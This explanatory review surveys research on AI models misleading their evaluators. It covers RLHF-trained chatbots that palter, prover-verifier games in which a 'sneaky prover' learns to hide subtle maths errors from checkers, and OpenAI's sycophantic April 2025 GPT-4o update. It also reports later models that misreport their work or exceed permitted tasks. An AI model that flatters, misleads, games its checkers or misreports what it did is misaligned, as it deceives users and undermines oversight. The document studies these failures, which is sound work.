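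The model's private answers had changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. If so, a developer could look for gaps between a model's beliefs and its claims without an expert in the subject. However, Wen and colleagues' probe of their model's internal activations did little better than guessing. Judging whether a television has a listed feature is also much simpler than judging whether an argument about a long story is sound. Liang and colleagues say that the index currently suits simple assistant tasks, and that the probability of one word may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

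*Machine Bullshit* also covers paltering, which means misleading someone without stating anything false. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Two models had one, and the table did not specify the third model's filter type. Before training, the chatbot recommended the cheaper of the two suitable models, at $302. Afterwards it recommended the third, at $268, as the "cheapest option that may meet your requirement" and praised its other features. A customer who checked each sentence would find no clear falsehood. To recognize that the answer was misleading, they would have to notice the word "may" or know that the other two models certainly had the filter.

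Paltering became more common and more harmful after training. Liang and colleagues estimated that it lowered the customer's benefit by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, on the scale from −1 to 1. Unfounded claims lowered it by between 0.5 and 0.6 both before and after training.

To find out whether people can recognise misleading answers, Liang and colleagues had 1,200 participants label answers written by language models, with ten people for each judgment. The participants barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement, their agreement was 0.11 for paltering (using true statements to mislead) and 0.03 for vague wording. They saw only the conversation, not the facts given to the chatbot, so they often could not know what an answer left out.

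Liang and colleagues suggest that vague wording is hard to spot without linguistic expertise or careful attention. They did not test this with linguists, but they showed another 300 people an AI judge's verdicts and reasoning. Participants agreed with the judge 89 to 96% of the time, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced them. The high agreement may therefore show that a confident explanation is persuasive, which is a reason to be cautious about giving evaluators an AI assistant.

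A related experiment also found that users' satisfaction is a poor sign of whether they are being misled. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective and told them to mislead people. People's odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. Because the advisers were told to mislead (intended sophistry), the experiment is evidence about people's judgment, not about RLHF.

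*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, goes further and argues that the preferences used in RLHF do not encode truth at all. This is too strong. Evaluators notice some errors, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did, so their approval rewards truth to the extent that they can recognise it.

### Whether knowing the outcome can replace expertise

In the shopping experiments, knowing the outcome largely substituted for expertise. An expert on televisions might have known that a product lacked 8K resolution, but a customer who had bought it could find out without knowing anything about televisions. Simulated outcomes also have an advantage over expert opinion as a training signal, because the chatbot's argument may persuade an expert but does not affect the outcome. The outcomes did not have to be very accurate. The average benefit was 0.18 when Llama-3.1-70B simulated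 them, and still 0.12 when the much smaller Llama-2-7B, the model in training, did so.

But users who see the outcome of a choice still may not know what the alternatives were. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see the prices. Two models had such racks, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that the $950 model was the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the advice looked good in hindsight. Someone who knew the market would have asked about the cheaper model. The researchers present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product they bought.

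The outcome also has to arrive soon enough for the evaluator to see it. *RLHS* proves a limit on how much the evaluator can miss when each step of consequences counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. If the evaluator sees N steps, the unseen steps account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in benefit. With γ at 0.9, that is up to 31% after ten steps and less than 1% after fifty.

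In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, simulated users gave some of their ratings after acting on the chatbot's advice, when they had seen only its early effects. The harmful action felt good at first, so they rated the chatbot more highly, and it learned to push users towards such actions. When harm takes years to appear, evaluators need to know the likely long-term effects of the advice, because early outcomes can make it seem good, as the chatbot does. A doctor, for example, would object to advice to take up smoking long before the patient fell ill.

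Users can't observe an outcome for many answers. A reader who accepts a wrong interpretation of a story, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, may never find out that it is wrong. Even when users can observe an outcome, luck can make bad advice look good, and a right conclusion can rest on a false explanation that misleads the user next time. Expertise is most useful in these cases, but the shopping experiments can't measure how useful, because every requirement in them was a simple fact that the user would discover after buying the product.

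## Maths solutions written to convince checkers of different ability

Measuring how much expertise helps requires an experiment that varies the checkers' ability. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, using language models of different sizes as checkers. People also judged some of the solutions, but the researchers did not compare more and less able people.

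*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had proposed the basic design, a game between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The prover argues for an answer whether or not it is correct, so its arguments are useful only as far as the verifier can check them. Kirchner and colleagues used a small verifier as a stand-in for a person checking the work of a more capable system. They call a solution legible if the checker can understand it well enough to spot any error.

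### How the game works

The prover is a language model that writes a solution ending in a numerical answer. The verifier is a smaller model that reads the problem and the solution and returns a score. Both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

The game has two goals. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x and 0 if not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for that solution, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance.

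- **Completeness:** the helpful prover h always gives right solutions, and the verifier accepts them. For every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. For every problem x and every such prover s, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Soundness means that the verifier never accepts an incorrect solution, even one designed to deceive it. Completeness requires the verifier to accept correct solutions, so it can't achieve soundness by rejecting everything.

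Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold at an equilibrium where the verifier commits to its strategy first and neither side can gain by changing its own. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution, and training real models is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. They therefore looked for approximate versions of the two conditions in their experiments.

Each round begins by training the verifier on pairs of solutions, as one would train a reward model. The true answers, rather than raters' choices, determine which solution should score higher. In the first round (round 0), the wrong solutions are the prover's natural mistakes.

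The prover then trains against this verifier in two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover for convincing wrong ones. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once should stop working. Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the data carry over.

The researchers instructed the sneaky prover to introduce a subtle flaw and warned it that it would get negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious, so this is a case of intended sophistry. They left the true answer out of the instructions and used it only to calculate the reward.

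The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. For a solution 2 points above average, the helpful prover gets a reward of 2 if the answer is right and −2 if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, whether its answer is right or wrong. The helpful prover is therefore penalised less for a wrong solution 0.5 points above average than for a right one that scores below average.

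Kirchner and colleagues chose this because a reward that prioritised the prover's role over convincingness worked less well. They suspect that under that reward the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky one without checking any maths. Human checkers could also come to rely on style instead of checking the maths if most of the bad answers they see come from one source.

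### Solutions trained only for correctness

As a baseline, the researchers trained the prover without a verifier and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose well above the starting model's. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

To find out how well people could check solutions, the researchers recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds per solution, without scratch paper, a calculator or ChatGPT. They paid the contractors for completing the work, not for being right, and did not tell them how they had done. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the prover, so a more accurate prover did not automatically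 make the task easier.

The paper does not describe the contractors' mathematical background, but grade-school problems require little of it. The contractors knew enough to check most steps but lacked the time and tools.

The evaluators judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate on those from the prover trained for correctness. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

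This may not conflict with Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which training on correctness raised the false positive rate much less than training on approval did. The contractors' errors include right solutions that they rejected as well as wrong ones that they accepted. The instructions told them to judge whether the whole solution was valid, while the researchers apparently sorted solutions into right and wrong by the final answer. A contractor who rejected garbled working with a correct final answer would then have been marked wrong, though many maths teachers would have rejected it too. Some of the increase must come from length, since a solution that works through a problem three times is hard to read in 45 seconds. The result shows that these solutions were hard to check, but it doesn't show that they were good at deceiving people.

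Training for correctness does not always have this effect. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for correctness on 40 kinds of reasoning task. They then removed the answer from its written reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini infer it, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only on tasks where the model's accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest that on many of the other tasks the model did not need its written reasoning to find the answer, so training for correctness did nothing to keep that reasoning clear.

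### What people caught after training against a verifier

The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent, and over successive rounds the contractors judged them more accurately and more quickly. By the end, people could check them about as well as the starting model's solutions, although the prover had become substantially more accurate. The training used none of the contractors' judgments, so solutions written to be checkable by a small model had also become easier for people to check, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues.

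The sneaky prover's errors became harder to find. An early solution, to a problem about the length of an exam, contained three false sums, including 45 + 90 = 110. In a later problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint and split the cost of the paint. Each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is to give 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it has the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. GPT-4's ratings of separate portions of the solutions showed the same change, with the average portion becoming sounder over the rounds while the worst stayed very poor.

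A less subtle solution from the same round treated November as having 11 days, and the verifier still scored it highly. The verifier evidently misses some errors that people would notice.

Contractors correctly labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's solutions at first, but the share fell as training went on. Nearly all of these solutions were wrong by the end of a round, so the decline amounts to a rising false positive rate. However, the evidence comes from an earlier pilot study with only ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, since practice should have made the contractors better at judging the later rounds.

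The finding about the helpful prover is much better supported, because it comes from the main study. The two findings are compatible. Solutions from a prover rewarded for being right became easier to judge, while those from a prover rewarded for being wrong probably became harder to judge. A clear, orderly layout helped in the first case and may have made the flaw harder to spot in the second.

### Larger and smaller verifiers

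Kirchner and colleagues measured how hard each verifier was to fool by training new provers solely to attack it. They used three rewards and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. They also ran the whole game with verifiers of several sizes while keeping the prover the same.

| Verifier's pretraining compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training became unstable and produced a weak prover with poor legibility |
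| One thousandth | Two of the three attacks could still fool the verifier until round 4 |
| One hundredth | No attack fooled the verifier after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover was accurate but hard to follow |

At relative sizes between a thousandth and a hundredth, larger verifiers were clearly harder to deceive. An attacker might still deceive them by training for more than 8,000 steps or using a method that the researchers did not try.

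The bottom row suggests that a more able checker isn't always better. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can simulate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they also say that poorly chosen training settings could explain the failures at both ends of the range. Legibility may also be poor because a checker that can fill in missing steps doesn't need the prover to write them down. If human approval works the same way, training on specialists' approval could produce answers that only specialists can follow. This is only a possibility, because the human data for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

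One of the three attacks resembles ordinary RLHF more than the sneaky role does, because the researchers rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score and did not ask it to be wrong. They also ran repeated rounds of training with this reward, stopping each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to fall that far. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. The benefit of a larger verifier therefore does not depend entirely on the prover being trained to mislead. But when contractors in the pilot judged solutions from this training, their accuracy did not change significantly from round to round.

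These findings are about model size, which is a loose analogy for human expertise. A larger model tends to be better at reading, arithmetic and following an argument, while a specialist may be better than other people at only one of these. After each round, the verifiers also received the latest deceptive solutions, correctly labelled, an advantage few human experts have. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's answers may never learn which approved answers were wrong. The study supports the idea that an able checker who keeps learning from exposed errors is hard to exploit, but it did not test able checkers who get no such corrections.

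In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. The errors of stronger models were harder to detect, even though those models hadn't been trained to convince these checkers. How much a checker's ability to solve problems helped it judge answers depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better checkers. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a certain threshold. When the researchers used checkers to filter a model's answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than a model with seven billion parameters, because neither improved the results much.

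A checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models checked their own solutions to very hard maths problems, and human annotators decided which steps were right. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would score the same on checking as on writing. A model that scores higher on checking has some ability to find errors, but it could still miss most of them.

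### The accuracy lost for checkable solutions

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained for correctness. If both accounts are right, the starting model scored about 40%.

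A prover with 60% accuracy gives twice as many wrong solutions as one with 80%, so people would approve fewer wrong solutions from it only if they accepted them less than half as often. The contractors' errors differed by nearly a factor of two, so on these rough figures the lost accuracy could cancel most of the benefit. This calculation treats all the contractors' errors as accepted wrong solutions, though not all of them were, and it ignores the value of being able to follow a right solution.

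The loss in accuracy may be larger than necessary. The prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so a style that helps the verifier may make the problem harder to solve. Kirchner and colleagues proposed letting one model solve the problem in any style and training another to rewrite the solution clearly.

Kim and Lee built a version of this with a solver that they trained for correctness and then froze. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for the verifier and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator tries to make a wrong answer convincing. Kim and Lee show it the true answer so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. They also relax completeness. The verifier must accept every correct solution from the prover (if c(x, h(x)) = 1, then v(x, h(x)) = 1), but the prover no longer has to solve every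 problem correctly. A system can then count as checkable even if it is often wrong, as long as the verifier catches the wrong answers.

The solver and translator used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The results below are from 1,024 test problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
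| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. This follows almost directly from the design, because a translator that copies the answer can't lose much accuracy even if its explanations are bad. Whether the explanations became easier to check is harder to establish, and Kim and Lee did no human study. They report that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured.

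The paper's example shows why a shorter solution is not always better. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. Before training, the translator's solution was wordy but included the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, it calculated that the library lent 126 books today, then stated the answer as 168 without showing the sum. The sneaky translator's solution also calculated today's 126 books, but gave 126 as the answer. The two solutions differ little except in the last line, and neither includes the addition that would show which answer is right.

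The solver's wrong answers are another problem, because a faithful translator has to explain those too. The reward penalises the translator for making such an explanation very convincing, but this penalty is at most about 1.7 points when training compares four explanations at a time, as it does here. The penalty for an explanation that the verifier rates below average is 2 points. The translator therefore always scores higher with an above-average defence of a wrong answer than with a below-average one, so the reward does little to encourage it to expose the solver's error.

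The comparison with the ordinary game is also less direct than it looks in the table. Kim and Lee's version of that game kept only about a quarter of the improvement from training for correctness, while OpenAI's kept half. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. They acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution, whereas the solver provides that space in the translator system. Giving the ordinary prover space to reason might recover some of the accuracy without a separate translator.

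Yu and colleagues avoided the loss in another way, by keeping a single model and adding rewards for reasoning that was sufficient and that actually affected the model's answer. The model was as accurate as one trained for correctness alone, and its reasoning improved on both properties. But they counted reasoning as sufficient if it pointed clearly to one answer, even a wrong one, so their measure doesn't show whether a reader would notice the error.

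## The ChatGPT update that users liked and expert testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in a trial liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged them in bad ideas. The main account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). In it, OpenAI describes its own mistake and gives no test scores, but it explains in some detail how it trained and checked the update.

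### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users soon complained. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). In a more worrying example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

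By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Few of the reported replies were wrong answers to factual questions. Whether a café has potential is partly a matter of opinion, and praising someone for stopping their medication is harmful mostly because of what they may do next. Without gold labels, nobody can calculate a false positive rate. The episode is evidence about whether experts notice flattery and unwarranted validation, but only indirect evidence about whether they would catch an error in a proof or a diagnosis.

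### An added reward for pleasing users

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things.

OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not describe the primary signal or say how much weight it gave the new one.

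An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering reply before training, and the existing reward scores the candid reply 1 point higher. Under the idealised formula given earlier, with β at 1, training lowers the share of flattering replies to 27%. If a change cuts the candid reply's lead by 0.4 points, the share is 35% instead, and a developer who doesn't measure flattery might miss the difference. Three such changes together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead and raise its share to 55%.

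Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and that this reward model was easy for the language model to exploit. He also wonders who presses the thumbs-up button. People press thumbs-down in frustration, but they may often press thumbs-up because a reply is pleasant. The person who rates a ChatGPT reply has usually written the prompt too, and Shapira and colleagues expected sycophancy to be worst in that situation. The episode fits their conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

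It is also unclear how new the use of these ratings was. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not rewarded models this way before, even though it had collected the ratings for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions them as a routine part of teaching its models. The change may have been that the ratings affected the reward more directly.

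Training may not fully explain the update's behaviour. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### The checks before launch

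OpenAI describes four main kinds of check on an update like this one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could cause, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No reported obstacle to launch |
| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
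| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the formal tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

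The user trial was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of users on the old one. Several versions of the update were tested this way. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of the version later released, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

However, the trial was not an independent check on the training, because it counted good user ratings as a sign of quality and training had rewarded the model for getting them. If the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people, flattery would also raise its ratings in the trial. The daily return rate had a similar weakness, since people may come back for praise as well as for useful answers.

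As far as OpenAI's account shows, the expert testers were outside evaluators, because training did not reward the model for winning their approval. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly. They spend significant time with each new model and try to judge whether it is helpful and respectful, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Their advantages were practice at evaluating models and a clear idea of the intended behaviour. OpenAI does not mention any specialists in medicine or psychology among them.

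Noticing the fault did not require this expertise, since ordinary users recognised the flattery within days of the release. But unlike the people in the trial, they could complain in words, whereas ratings and usage figures could not identify flattery as the problem. There were also far more of them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even if only one in 100,000 had objected publicly, that would have been 5,000 people. The testers noticed a problem before release, presumably from far fewer conversations.

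### Whether the testers recognised sycophancy

OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. On this account, they noticed an effect of the problem without recognizing it as sycophancy, so those deciding on the launch had good scores and only a vague warning.

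Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team thought HH felt off. They report that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy.

The article describes the channel before it describes the launch decision, but it doesn't say when the team created the channel. If the channel existed before the launch, at least some of the experts had identified the fault, and OpenAI gave their judgment too little weight. If the team created it afterwards, OpenAI's account could be complete. Both accounts can also be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a test finding.

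The version that OpenAI restored, a March release known internally as GG, raises doubts about how well the testers could detect the fault. OpenAI described GG as more balanced. But before the rollback, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They don't report what the testers had thought of GG. The testers may have objected and been overruled again, or they may have missed a milder version of the same fault, because people who compare each update with the one before can easily overlook a gradual change.

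### How much weight to give an uneasy tester

Before the launch, OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' subjective doubts, even though its test scores and trial results were good. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

Lambert explains why such a decision is tempting. A developer may have hundreds of measurements of a new model, and AI researchers are used to improving whatever they can measure. Models that feel odd are also common, and it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. He says many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved strangely. A developer that withheld every model that made a tester uneasy might withhold many that most users would find better.

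To judge how seriously to take a warning, a developer needs to know how often testers object to harmless updates. OpenAI has not published a count, and the five major updates it had released in GPT-4o's first year were too few for a reliable estimate. Suppose, generously, that the testers had objected to the bad update and raised no concerns about four harmless ones. Testers who object to half of all harmless updates would still have a 6% chance of producing that record.

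*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, proposes giving the testers a veto. If they agreed that something was wrong, the company would have to persuade them before it could launch. The commentary also proposes a weaker rule, that the company at least find out why the testers are uneasy before it decides. The weaker rule seems better while the rate of false alarms is unknown, because a false alarm would lead to a few days of investigation instead of a blocked release.

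A complaint about tone could have led OpenAI to run a sycophancy test like the one Anthropic had developed in 2022. A standard test might not have been enough, since the public sycophancy tests that Williams and colleagues ran often failed to detect the harmful behavior their models had learned from user feedback. The testers could also have tried to invite flattery, for example by presenting a foolish business plan.

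### OpenAI's promises and its later releases

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, based on qualitative judgments "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try certain updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. In its first statement, it had said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

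OpenAI did not promise to stop rewarding models for thumbs-up ratings, which *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* considers a serious omission. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI later reported that GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was more than two thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. This suggests that the company had begun to measure sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether testers' opinions had gained any influence.

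There seems to be no public report of OpenAI blocking a release over sycophancy. However, in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly over deception. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

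The reports differ on how much human judgment contributed to the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* emphasises poor results on tests of how well the model followed instructions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers voiced. Both can be true, since researchers run and interpret the tests. But the model had done poorly on the tests, so this case doesn't show that OpenAI would keep its 2025 promise to block a model that scores well but makes its testers uneasy.

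The next release came closer to that situation. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. People with early access had reported that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks and wrote confusing summaries, despite excellent benchmark scores (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed. The complaints were mostly about the models' usefulness, and OpenAI may have acted on some of them. But the late changes also mean that some early testers, including those who praised the models, had judged a different version from the one released.

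OpenAI did disclose a weakness related to deception. In its safety report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it acknowledged that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, had also fallen short on honest reporting, but the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much of that fault remained in the released models.

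## Specialists judging answers in their own field

OpenAI's testers were experts on how its models should behave. Other researchers asked specialists to judge answers in their own field. Some of these researchers recorded which of two answers a specialist preferred, and others recorded whether the specialist noticed an error.

A specialist can be good at choosing the better of two answers but bad at noticing errors, or the reverse. A law professor may prefer an answer that contains a mistake because the alternative is worse, and a doctor may notice a mistake in an answer and still find the rest useful. RLHF rewards a model for producing answers that evaluators prefer, while the false positive rate depends on whether evaluators notice errors.

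None of these studies compared a model before and after training on human approval, so they can't show how that training changed its answers. They can only show whether specialists accept fewer wrong answers than other people do. Researchers planted the errors in some studies, while in others the model made them when answering normally. Some of the model's own errors may come from training on approval, but these studies can't identify which.

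### Law professors who preferred a model to their colleagues

Contract law is a useful field for comparing preference with correctness, because some of its questions have settled answers and others are open to argument. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught contract law from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues, without doing research or spending more than about three minutes on each. Two Google systems answered all 40 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no reference material, while NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

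The professors then judged pairs of unlabelled answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student, with no option to call a tie. When one answer came from a model and the other from a colleague, they chose the model's about 75% of the time. Each of the 16 professors chose the models' answers in at least 56% of these comparisons. The professors' own answers won between 3% and 51% of comparisons with the models' answers, depending on which professor wrote them.

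Legal specialists, judging blind, consistently chose the models' answers over the ones their colleagues had written. The colleagues' answers were quick, and a professor with half an hour and a library would probably have written better ones. The 16 volunteers also came from a pool of 60, and professors at the most prestigious schools were more likely to take part. But neither point explains such a consistent preference for the models' answers.

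Writing style explains some of the models' wins. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer, including length, organisation, confidence and the use of legal sources. Only length was significantly associated with winning, and answers that scored as more readable tended to lose. The models won more often than these features predicted, which suggests that the professors also preferred the content of their answers. This is limited evidence of quality, because that content could include confident but incorrect descriptions of court decisions.

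Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning, which is the closest the study came to measuring whether they noticed errors. They flagged about 12% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the models'. Nobody independently established which answers were wrong, so the lower rate may mean that the models made fewer harmful mistakes or that their mistakes were harder to notice.

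The second explanation would account for the whole difference only if the professors noticed harm in a colleague's answer 3.4 times as often as in a model's. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, RLHF reduced the share of wrong answers that readers rejected by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8. If the professors' ability to notice mistakes differed by the same factor, that would account for about half of the gap in flags, though law professors and hurried readers may differ too much for the comparison to be more than a rough guide.

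Salinas and colleagues also considered whether the best professors saw flaws that the others missed. They rated each professor by how often other judges chose that professor's answers, and found no sign that higher-rated professors were more likely to reject the models' answers. With only 16 judges, they could have missed a moderate difference. The ratings also came from the same group's preferences, so they could not reveal an error that the whole group tended to overlook.

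The professors agreed with one another more often than a shared preference for the models would explain. Agreement was highest on policy questions, at about 77%. Salinas and colleagues take the agreement as evidence of a common professional standard, which is plausible, but it could also reflect misconceptions shared by people with the same training.

### How to find out whether the professors were right

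Twenty of the 40 questions asked for a summary of a case or statute or for an explanation of legal doctrine, and Salinas and colleagues say that such answers can be judged for accuracy. Lawyers with a legal database and no time limit could check these answers directly and mark each one right or wrong. There should be about 120 answers to check, 40 from the models and some 80 from the professors.

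The most informative comparisons would then pair a right answer with a wrong one. The professors' preferences would be good evidence of correctness if they nearly always chose the right answer, but a poor guide if they often chose a model's wrong answer over a colleague's right one, even if the models were right more often overall. The models won about as often on these questions as on hypothetical cases and policy questions. This could mean that the models knew the law well or that accuracy had little influence on the professors' choices, and the marks would show which.

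Some questions rested on a student's misunderstanding of the law, so they are a good test for sycophancy. Judges preferred the models' answers about as often on these questions as on the rest. The win rate doesn't show whether the models corrected the student's mistake or explained the law so fluently that the judges didn't penalize them for leaving it uncorrected.

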